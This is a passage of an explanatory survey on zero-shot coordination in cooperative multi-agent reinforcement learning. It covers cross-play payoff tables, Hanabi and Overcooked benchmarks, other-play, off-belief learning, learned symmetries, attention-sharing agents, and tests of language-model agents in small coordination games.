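# Zero-shot coordination: training agents for partners they have never met, and assessing partner strategies with games and graphs

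## Shared-reward games, strategies and the table of who works with whom

Zero-shot coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. The goal is to train an agent that works well with a partner it has never met, on a task where both receive one shared reward. "Zero-shot" means that the two are scored without having practiced together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem under that name, using the example of self-driving cars from different firms that have to deal with each other in traffic without having trained together. Agents face the same difficulty with human partners.

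The usual way of training a cooperative team does badly when agents play with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues used one of the strongest learning methods of the time to train twelve agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. The training runs differed only in random seeds and details of the neural network. Agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner from their own run, but 2.52 with partners from other runs, over 10,000 games per pair. In one mismatched pair, the first agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second read it as a request to play its second card. Each meaning was a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only if both partners share it, like driving on the left.

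### One reward for everyone

In a shared-reward game, two or more players act, the situation changes, and every player receives the same number of points, so nobody gains at a partner's expense. Players can still fail because they lack skill or misread each other.

This makes a partner's unexpected move harmful in a way that an opponent's is not. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give a two-move example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive version, the agent plans for the strongest reply and expects 3 points, but the human blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent expects the human to pick the best branch, for 8 points, but the human picks the other one and both get 1, the worst result available. Chess and poker programs can therefore learn by playing themselves and still do well against strangers, but a cooperative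 agent trained this way has no guarantee of doing well with a new partner.

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As defined by Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, it has N agents and a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment. At each step t, agent i receives an observation oᵢ, which may reveal only part of the state, and chooses an action aᵢ. The current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, P(s′ | s, a), and every agent receives the same reward, r = R(s, a). The process is called decentralised because each agent chooses its actions using only its own observations.

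A strategy, or policy, is a complete rule that turns everything an agent has observed and done so far into probabilities for its next action. In practice a strategy is usually one trained neural network. For two agents with strategies π¹ and π², the expected return is

J(π¹, π²) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E is the average over all the chance in the game and in the strategies, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 in a game of fixed length, J is the average total score.

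### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play training adjusts π¹ and π² together to maximize J(π¹, π²), so a self-play score is the joint score of strategies that trained together. A cross-play score is the joint score of agents from separate training runs. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) attribute the mismatch between self-play and cross-play to the agents' experience. During training, an agent meets only the situations that it and its own partner create, and a stranger leads it into others.

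They illustrate this with a small signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. Bob sees the signal and guesses the number, for +1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. Either of them can also bail out for 0. A pair that trains together settles on a private code. One pair may learn 1→A, 2→B, 3→C, 4→D, and another 1→A, 2→C, 3→B, 4→D. Suppose that a third pair learns 1→B, 2→C, 3→D, 4→A, that the four numbers are equally likely, and that every Bob sticks to his own code. The average totals are then:

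| | Bob 1 | Bob 2 | Bob 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice 1** | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| **Alice 2** | 0 | 16 | −8 |
| **Alice 3** | −16 | −8 | 16 |

Alice 1 and Bob 2 agree on the numbers 1 and 4 but swap 2 and 3, so their gains and losses cancel out. Alice 1 and Bob 3 agree on none of the numbers. Each of the three original pairs plays perfectly together, but mismatched pairs would, on average, score higher by bailing out every time.

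This is a payoff matrix, a table of the average joint score for every pairing of strategies. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the remaining cells hold the cross-play scores. Wolski and colleagues define the entry in row i and column j as J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²), the return when run i supplies the first player and run j the second. Where the two seats differ, the cross-play score of a pair is the average over both ways of seating it:

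XP(i, j) = ½ [J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)]

For S training runs, mean self-play is the average of the S diagonal cells, and mean cross-play is the average of the other S(S − 1) cells. In the signalling table these are 16 and −8, a gap of 24. A large gap means that the agents rely on conventions specific to their own run. Agents that play equally badly with everyone have a small gap, so a small gap alone doesn't show that agents coordinate well.

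A best response to a partner is the strategy that earns the highest score with that partner. A best response to a mixture of partners is the strategy that earns the highest average score over the mixture. The partners usually come from a population, a set of strategies trained or written beforehand. Once the partners are fixed, they are part of the environment. As Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, any ordinary reinforcement learning method can then search for a best response.

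If Bob is equally likely to meet each of the three Alices, Bob 2 does best of the three Bobs, averaging about 2.7 points. A Bob who guesses 1 on signal A, 2 on C and 4 on D, and bails out on B, averages 4. A Bob with a memory does better still. The game reveals the true number after each round, so he can work out which Alice he has and then use her code. None of the original pairs had any reason to learn this, because each Bob had only met one Alice.

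### Treating the table as a game

Once the matrix is filled in, a researcher can study it as a small game, separate from the original card or kitchen game. A move in the small game is the choice of a whole trained network, rather than a single action such as stepping left or giving a hint. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics (2025)* describes how this simplification leaves out the states of the original game, so that payoffs depend only on which strategies meet.

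The general approach is empirical game-theoretic analysis. Game theory traditionally starts from an explicit model of the players, their possible actions and their payoffs. In the empirical version, researchers build the model from simulations. They run the strategies with or against each other many times, average the results into a table, and analyse it. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) report that the first published case they could find was in William Walsh's 2001 dissertation on bidding in supply chains. Researchers have since applied the approach to areas including auctions, poker and cyber-security.

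Wellman and colleagues also describe how such a table departs from the real game. The simulator may be only an approximation, the entries are noisy because they average a finite number of runs, and the table covers only the strategies that somebody put into it. The last limitation matters most for zero-shot coordination, because the partner of interest is by definition missing. For example, the Bob with a memory is not in the three-by-three table, and no analysis of its nine numbers would reveal that he is possible. Filling in a table can also take a lot of computation. Twelve agents make 144 ordered pairings, which at 10,000 games each comes to 1.44 million games, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of seats.

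Lanctot and colleagues had built tables of this kind three years before Hu and colleagues. They measured the loss as the diagonal mean minus the off-diagonal mean, divided by the diagonal mean. One of their games was laser tag, which mixes cooperation with competition, so each table entry is the sum of both players' rewards. On a small laser-tag map the means were 30.44 and 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a map where the players could see a smaller share of the area, the loss reached 71.7%. In an apple-gathering game, where neither player needs the other, it was 0.3%. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much a task requires the players to coordinate.

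A single bad training run can distort the average over such a table. With twelve agents, each one appears in 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells, or a sixth of them. Hu and colleagues found that one group's mean cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 21.09 when they left out the worst of its twelve agents. Ideally, each agent in the table would come from a separate team that wrote its own program, but nearly everyone runs one program with different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues tested this shortcut in a cooperative game called Yokai, using eleven versions of one training method that differed in code-level details. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, which supports the shortcut for that method and that game.

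### Hanabi

Hanabi is for two to five players, who all win or lose together. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own.

On a turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. A hint uses up one of eight shared information tokens.
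- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour, it goes on the stack, and completing a stack also recovers a token. If it is not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after somebody draws the last card. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the game as a research problem, follows the published rules and gives 0 to a team that loses all its lives, but much other research lets the team keep its points. This choice hardly affects the scores of partners who understand each other, but it affects strangers' scores a good deal, so cross-play scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same scoring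 rule.

The game is hard for strangers because hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, too few to spell out both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards it needs. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. People do this from their first game. A beginner told only that one card is red will often assume that it is playable, because there seems to be no other reason to mention it. Trained agents also give hints extra meaning, but the meanings are arbitrary. In one of Bard and colleagues' runs, colour hints came to mean that the partner could probably discard its fourth card. In another, the choice of colour told the partner which card to play. When they crossed eleven such agents in two-player games, every agent scored 20 or more with its own partner (the diagonal of the table), but some scored close to zero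 with every other partner.

Later results suggest that the training method accounts for much of this. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a standard learning method. With two players, the agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play; with four, they scored 24.59 and 0.31. The researchers then raised the entropy bonus, a training term that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, and had the trained agents always take their likeliest action. The two-player scores became 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, close to the ceiling, which is somewhat below 25 because some deals make a perfect score impossible. In Yokai, however, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

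### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built the other common test, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. Each cook has six actions: moving in any of four directions, staying put, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. A game usually lasts 400 steps. Later versions add tomatoes and a choice of orders.

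Unlike Hanabi, the game is fully observable, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased (2023)* notes. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, but neither knows what the other is about to do. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. It would be quicker for the human to add the onion, and the agent is better placed to serve the soup. An agent that expects perfect play goes for a dish, but the human, who has not thought it through, goes for one too.

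The five standard layouts require different amounts of teamwork. The descriptions below combine those from Carroll and colleagues with fuller ones from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

| Layout | Kitchen | Does it force cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with a single pot | No. The main problem is bumping into each other. |
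| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas with two pots between them; one cook is close to the serving area, the other close to the onions | No. Each cook can make soup alone, but dividing the work is faster. |
| Coordination Ring | A small ring, with onions, dishes and serving area in one corner and the pots in the opposite one | No, but the cooks have to avoid blocking each other on the way round. |
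| Forced Coordination | Two separate areas: onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving area on the other | Yes. Neither cook can serve a soup alone. |
| Counter Circuit | A larger ring around a long counter, with narrow aisles | No, but passing onions across the counter saves the walk round it. |

Forced Coordination is the only one of the five Overcooked layouts in which an agent cannot score alone. In the other four, a competent agent can score while mostly ignoring its partner, which is one reason some researchers doubt how well Overcooked scores measure coordination.

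## What coordinating with a stranger requires

The definition of zero-shot coordination does not specify who the unfamiliar partner will be. Researchers have assumed three kinds of partner, and an agent that is ideal for one kind can score zero with another.

### Fellow designers, arbitrary teammates and people

When Hu and colleagues introduced the problem in 2020, the stranger they had in mind was an agent from another designer who is solving the same problem. The designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, which has to work for games they have not yet seen, but each then trains alone. They share no labels for the parts of a game, so they cannot rely on conventions such as "always take the left one" or "red means play". The research question is which training method they should all agree on.

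Ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and three co-authors described in 2010, drops the assumption that the partner has prepared to work with strangers. A typical case is a robot that joins an existing football team. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) treat ad hoc teamwork as finding a best response to a distribution of teammates. Since the designer seldom knows that distribution, much of the research studies agents that learn about their teammates during play.

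In the third version, the strangers are people. They don't follow an agreed training method, but they aren't arbitrary partners either, because they share a language, habits and sometimes taught conventions. Designers can record people playing and train an agent to suit them, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked. Hu and colleagues hoped to do without such data by using two separate training runs to imitate two people who have each reasoned alone before meeting. A later section covers experiments on whether methods built for fellow designers also suit people.

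Two older ideas from game theory resemble the fellow-designer version. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who have lost each other in New York City would go to meet. People can often solve such problems because some places, which Schelling called focal points, stand out. A focal point depends on labels, since a famous station stands out only to people who know about it. Agents without shared labels can use only the structure of the game, which is where each action leads and what reward it brings.

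An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and many games have several. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, published in 1988, picks one for any game, and the choice doesn't depend on what the actions are called. Treutlein and colleagues note two main differences from zero-shot coordination. Harsanyi and Selten also had to deal with players who prefer different equilibria, which cannot happen when everyone receives the same reward. And nobody could compute their solution for a game as large as Hanabi, so designers need a learning method instead.

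### The lever game

A small game from Hu and colleagues shows how much the choice of partner matters. Two players each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers have no labels, strangers can only pick at random, which earns them 0.1 on average. But if one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, it is the only one of its kind, so strangers can both pick it without having spoken and earn 0.9.

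Self-play training never chooses the 0.9 lever, because a pair that trains together can earn 1 with any of the other nine. Each run picks one of those nine arbitrarily, so its agents earn 1 with their own partner but an average of 1/9, or about 0.11, with an agent from another run. Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, picks the 0.9 lever.

A designer who expects to meet self-play agents should instead choose one of the nine levers that pay 1. Self-play agents spread their choices over those nine, so this earns 1/9 on average, while the 0.9 lever would earn nothing.

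| Agent's training | Score with a stranger trained the same way | Score with a stranger trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Other-play | 0.9 | 0 |
| Best response to self-play agents | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The better lever therefore depends on the mix of partners. If a share p of them pull the 0.9 lever and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9p on average and pulling any other lever earns (1 − p)/9. The 0.9 lever is the better choice once p exceeds 1/9.1, or about 11%. When the partners are people, a designer has to measure p, because it cannot be worked out from the payoffs alone. Many people would probably notice the odd lever out, but if the levers stood in a row, some might choose the first or the middle one.

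### Other-play

Other-play relies on the symmetries of a game. A symmetry φ renames states, actions and observations without changing any probability or reward. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers but must leave the 0.9 lever in place. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 permutations of the five colours. A symmetry also turns one strategy into another. If a strategy π hints red to mean "play your newest card", then φ(π) might hint blue to mean the same thing.

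Where self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²), other-play maximizes

J_OP(π) = E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where E is the average over all symmetries φ, each equally likely. The agent trains with a partner that plays the same strategy under a random renaming. A strategy of always pulling one particular lever out of the nine scores only 1/9 by this measure, since the partner's lever has been shuffled. The 0.9 lever still scores 0.9.

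Hu and colleagues argue that no other agreed method can do better. Their proof has four steps:

1. Renaming everything for both players at once changes nothing, so J(π¹, π²) = J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)).
2. If φ is a fixed symmetry and φ′ runs through all the symmetries, then φ followed by φ′ also runs through all of them, once each. A random renaming on top of another renaming is therefore still a uniformly random renaming.
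3. Together, these two facts show that J_OP(π) equals the average of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)), with φ₁ and φ₂ drawn independently. This is the score of two players who each use a randomly renamed version of π.
4. Without labels, a training method has no means of preferring π to φ(π), so it must produce every renamed version equally often. Two designers who share a method that produces π will therefore score J_OP(π) on average. Other-play makes this number as large as possible, so neither designer gains by changing method, and no other shared method earns more.

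Other-play gives each player its own random renaming at the start of every training game, and the player sees the whole game through it. The rest of the training stays the same, so designers can add other-play to almost any self-play method if they know the game's symmetries.

Hu and colleagues added it to the Hanabi method whose agents had done so badly with strangers. They also tried it together with an auxiliary task, in which the network learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or neither for certain. With twelve agents per method, the average scores were:

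| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered self-play scores and greatly raised cross-play scores. The auxiliary task alone did slightly better than other-play alone, although the task has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on the literal content of the hints.

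Among agents trained with other-play, those with the smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly, and cross-play scores fell as the networks grew. One of the worst-matched agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours cannot remove a convention that treats them all alike.

### When other-play has more than one answer

Step 4 of the proof assumes that other-play has only one best strategy, apart from renamed versions of it. Treutlein and colleagues found a very small game in which this is false. Two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They score 1 in a round if their choices match and −1 if they don't, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round.

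In the first round the players can only choose at random, for an average of 0. Half of the time they match by luck, and they can then use their success to coordinate. One way is for both to repeat their choice, and the other is for both to switch. If they failed to match, they choose at random again. Either plan earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, which is the best possible score under other-play. But when one player repeats and the other switches, every lucky match leads to a certain miss:

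| | Repeat | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Switch** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Renaming the levers doesn't help. A symmetry applies to the whole game, so a player who repeats under the old names also repeats under the new ones. If training finds each plan half of the time, two strangers earn 0 on average, the same as players who choose at random throughout. When Hu and colleagues used other-play without the auxiliary task, a gap of more than 8 points remained between self-play and cross-play. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from the same kind of tie between plans, rather than from imperfect training.

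"A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" defines a label-free coordination game. Its players are the designers, called principals, and each one's move is to choose a learning algorithm. Each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly scrambled names, runs the algorithm on it to get a strategy for the whole team, and keeps one player's part. The parts are then translated back into the original game and played together once, and all the designers receive the resulting score. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that gets the highest score when every designer uses it. Plain other-play is not optimal in the two-round lever game, because it sometimes learns to repeat and sometimes to switch.

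They fix this by adding a tie-breaking function, which gives every strategy a number that doesn't depend on names. Each designer trains several strategies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest number. In their experiments, all designers used the same neural network with random weights as the function. Before a record of play goes into the network, a program replaces the names with numbers in order of first appearance. Pulling the same lever twice becomes "0, 0" whatever the lever is called, and pulling two different levers becomes "0, 1". The network turns each record into a number, and the strategy's number is the average over many games.

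Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free problem, and that no designer gains by switching to another method while the others use it. Two strangers who both use it earn the full other-play score, which is 0.5 in the two-round game. When each designer chose among up to 32 trained strategies, the measured cross-play scores came close to the theoretical best.

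They solved the problem as stated but concluded that it was the wrong problem. A random network that everybody has copied is itself an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without such conventions. The proof holds equally well for a function that happens to favour switching, even though "repeat what worked" seems a reasonable principle for two strangers to arrive at.

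A second game makes the difficulty worse by adding a third round in which one player has an extra task, so the two players are no longer interchangeable. After a mismatch in the first round, the best strategy under other-play is for one designated player to switch to the other's lever while the partner stays put. This guarantees a match in the second round, but there is no sensible basis for deciding which player should move. Strangers would naturally choose at random after a mismatch, but this earns an average of 0.5 in the second round instead of 1, so an algorithm that is optimal in the label-free problem can never learn to do it.

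Treutlein and colleagues propose a looser definition instead. Designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm, but not labels, random seeds, parameters or code, and each writes a separate program. The researchers admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they don't formalize the definition.

Five years later, the Yokai experiment by Wolski and colleagues tested part of this definition by training agents with 22 versions of other-play. The versions differed in such things as network type, learning-rate schedule and discount factor. The researchers discarded eleven whose agents played badly even with the partners they had trained with. Other-play still worked despite the differences among the remaining eleven. But one team wrote all the versions, so the test could not include the misunderstandings that arise when separate teams read the same description.

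### Taking past moves literally

Other-play does not rule out a convention such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card", because it breaks no symmetry. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to stop agents from reading arbitrary meanings into each other's moves.

The agent plans as if all players, including itself, have followed a fixed strategy π₀ so far and will follow a new strategy π₁ from now on. In the simplest case, π₀ is random. A hint that a card is green then shows only that the card is green, because a random player would have been just as likely to give it whatever else was true. The agent can still give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts.

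Formally, let τⁱ be everything that agent i has seen and done so far. Several true histories τ of the game could have produced τⁱ, and B₀(τ | τⁱ) is the probability of each if all past moves came from π₀. The value of an action a is the expected total reward when τ is drawn from B₀, the agent takes action a, and everyone follows π₁ afterwards. Written Q(a | τⁱ), this value fixes the new strategy:

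π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τⁱ)/T)

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The temperature T is a small positive number, and the smaller it is, the more reliably the agent takes the best action.

Hu and colleagues prove that for a given π₀ and T this has exactly one solution. At the last move of the game, the values depend only on B₀, which π₀ determines. Those values determine π₁ at that move, which determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Ordinary self-play can have many consistent solutions, because the meaning of a hint depends on how the partner will interpret it, which in turn depends on what the hint means. With a single solution there are no ties to break, and the designers don't need to know the symmetries.

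In a toy game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob can guess which it is or decline and earn half a point. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Pairs trained by self-play use the light and earn 10, but half of them use "on" for the cat and half for the dog, so agents from different pairs are equally likely to score 10 or −10 together.

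Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if a random Alice had set it, so he learns nothing from it and declines to guess, earning 0.5. Alice expects this and compares the 0.5 with 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the wall. She removes the wall, and every pair of strangers earns 5. This result depends on assuming random play only for past moves. An Alice who learned a best response to a random Bob would expect him to guess at random even with the wall gone, so she would end the game for 1 point. Hu and colleagues found this when they tried a hierarchy of best responses that began with a random player.

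Hanabi has too many possible histories to list, so "Off-Belief Learning" first trained a network to guess an agent's own hand, assuming all past moves were random. The agent then learned from imagined continuations that started from those guesses. Repeating this process produced a series of levels, each of which assumes that past moves came from the level before it. Level 2 therefore expects past moves to come from a level 1 partner who was trying to share useful facts.

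The researchers compared these agents with three other kinds of agent that had not taken part in their training. Rank Bot was trained with other-play and uses rank hints to tell its partner to play a card. Color Bot uses colour hints in much the same way. Clone Bot imitates human play from recorded games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
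| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

At level 1, off-belief agents earn nearly 21 points in Hanabi with no conventions. At level 4, they score almost as high as other-play agents in self-play and 2 points higher in cross-play. The difference is larger when the partners come from other methods. Other-play does very well with Rank Bot, which is one of its own five runs, but badly with Color Bot. The off-belief agents have no such drop, which matters if the stranger did not follow the agreed method.

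Off-belief learning needs players to take turns. If both players move at once and only once, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, and the method is the same as self-play. A designer can put simultaneous moves into an artificial order and hide the first move from the player who goes second, but the order can change the resulting strategy, so the designers would have to agree on the order as well.

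Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, later compared people with agents at these levels. For every card played in Hanabi, they calculated the exact probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They subtracted the actual failure rate and called the difference the convention gap. A large gap means that players know more than the hints literally tell them. The gap rose from 1.57 percentage points for level-1 agents to 21.68 for level-5 agents, and it was 26.16 for people, measured over 9,017 plays on a public website.

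This extra margin came mostly from a few unusual situations. The most striking was when a player hints at one card and the partner takes it as a signal to play a different card. After colour hints like this, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level-5 agents. On the conventions that people and agents both use, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, so a higher level alone doesn't make agents human-like.

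Skill doesn't explain the difference, since level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points a game and the people averaged 18.52. The website's players belong to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the result may not apply to casual players. A partner for players like these would have to know conventions that are in the community's handbook but not in the rules of the game.

### Finding symmetries, or doing without them

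Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and in a complicated game nobody may have one. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) lets each designer learn the list, and it also broadens the definition of a symmetry. An ordinary symmetry has to leave the whole game unchanged, while an expected return symmetry only has to turn every strategy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one. Suppose two players can coordinate on either of two actions, one of which gives a reward immediately and the other the same reward a step later. Swapping the actions changes the course of the game, so it isn't an ordinary symmetry. The broader definition includes it because it turns one good convention into an equally good one, which a stranger might well have adopted.

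To find these symmetries in Hanabi, each designer trains six strategies by self-play and freezes them. The designer then picks two actions to swap and trains a network to rewrite the observations so that the altered strategies still score as highly as before. After trying 64 randomly chosen swaps, the designer keeps the eleven results that preserve the score best and uses them in place of the colour permutations in other-play. The six strategies have to keep some randomness in their choices, because otherwise the search would miss situations that good players never reach but a stranger might.

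With five agents per method, the average scores were:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO, a standard learning method | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| The same with other-play, all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| The same with other-play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Eleven imperfect symmetries of the wider kind did far better than the complete list of ordinary ones. The benefit of other-play also depends heavily on the underlying method. The same colour permutations gave 8.61 points here, 15.32 with the 2020 base method and 21.77 in the comparison with off-belief learning.

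The results are less encouraging in OvercookedV2, a version of the kitchen game in which cooks have different information. On one layout, learned symmetries raised average cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the agents became much worse with their own partners.

The method also cannot break every tie. In a two-round game with three levers, where a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0, Muglich and colleagues found that all five of their agents learned exactly the six possible shuffles of the levers. If the players miss in the first round, both can move to the lever neither has used, and if they match, both can stay, so a pair scores 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 on average. With two levers, a miss leaves no unused lever, and no renaming turns "repeat" into "switch", so learned symmetries have the same problem that Treutlein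 and colleagues described.

Forkel and colleagues then showed that designers can sometimes do without symmetries. The entropy bonus that gave their Hanabi agents 24.45 points in cross-play has a theoretical justification. If the bonus is large enough, learning from any starting point leads to the same joint strategy, which treats symmetrical options alike. This happens because only choosing completely at random maximizes the bonus itself, and a large bonus removes the competing optima that the game's rewards create. The proof assumes that the strategy is a table of probabilities rather than a neural network, and that learning steps are exact and infinitely small. An earlier version also covered noisy steps of ordinary size, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake.

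In two-player Hanabi, this simple change beat the paper's own version of off-belief learning, which scored 24.30. However, the single strategy it leads to may be poor. In a variant of the cat-and-dog game, Alice loses 8 points for showing Bob the animal, but if he then guesses correctly they still finish with 2 points, against 1 for ending the game. As long as the bonus is large, Bob keeps guessing at random even when he can see the animal. Alice cannot rely on him to earn back the 8 points, so she learns to end the game.

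### Signals during the game

All of these methods remove arbitrary conventions, which sometimes leaves nothing useful to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five, and no card stands out the way the 0.9 lever does. Other-play shuffles the colours and positions separately for each player, and its agents score at chance, about 0.2, even with their own partners. Self-play agents always succeed with their own partner but fall to chance with strangers. None of the entropy bonuses tested, across a very wide range, raised cross-play above chance.

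The new method, MATE, lets agents see what their partner is attending to, much as two people at a table would look at the card they had in mind and watch each other's eyes. Each agent's network has an attention map showing which parts of the image it weights most heavily. At every step, the agent receives its partner's map from the previous step as an extra layer of its own image. During training, the agent also earns reward for attending to relevant objects, especially those its partner is about to attend to. The agents have seven steps to converge on a card before they choose.

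MATE agents picked the same card 87% of the time with their own partner and 82% of the time with a stranger. Agents trained without other-play relied on private conventions and did no better than chance with strangers. Removing the partner's map, or the training term for relevant objects, also reduced performance with strangers to chance.

MATE's advantage was smaller in harder games. Benintendi and colleagues used a foraging task in which two agents must collect each apple together. MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, against 0.229 for the standard method. On an OvercookedV2 layout where only one cook knows the recipe, it scored 132.2, against 116.8 (standard error 10.9) for other-play and 125.3 (standard error 14.4) for the best entropy setting, so the ranking is uncertain. The cooks' fields of view overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps, which limited what they could learn from each other's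 attention.

MATE also requires more agreement than the original problem allowed. Both agents must produce attention maps and send them in a form the other can read. During training, the program translates each map from one player's scrambled view into the other's, so the players can in effect point at the same card. Players in the lever game cannot point this way. The results show what designers could gain by agreeing on a communication channel as well as a training method. These results don't apply to a stranger who sends no map, and the researchers have not tested the method with people.

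### Language models and the return of labels

Agents built on large language models read a description of the game in words, so they always see its labels. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave such agents nine small coordination games, including the cat-and-dog game with a 5-point penalty for removing the wall. They told each agent in the prompt that its partner would be an independent agent, and asked for a strategy that would do well in cross-play.

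Most of the models did not take the safe 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean the cat, though in one game its reasoning acknowledged that neither meaning had an inherent advantage. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "light on" for the dog as the natural convention and guessed wrong. Several other models switched the light on whichever animal they saw, which gives Bob no information. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%, and switched the light on in all the others.

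More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe solution that larger ones missed. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

Labels can help these agents coordinate, as Schelling described, but they can also add a competing solution. In one game, players could coordinate either on an option whose description stood out or on one that the payoffs singled out. The models wrote programs for this game that chose inconsistently between the two, so the programs failed to match.

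Hayler and colleagues propose a remedy close to the original idea of an agreed method. Every agent receives the same short text of general coordination principles, which doesn't mention any particular game. With this text in their prompts, the agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and earned 5. The researchers also used a program to search for better principles, and some of those it found outperformed the handwritten ones. As with other-play, the benefit depends on the other designers adopting the same text.

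## Covering possible partners with a fixed, diverse population

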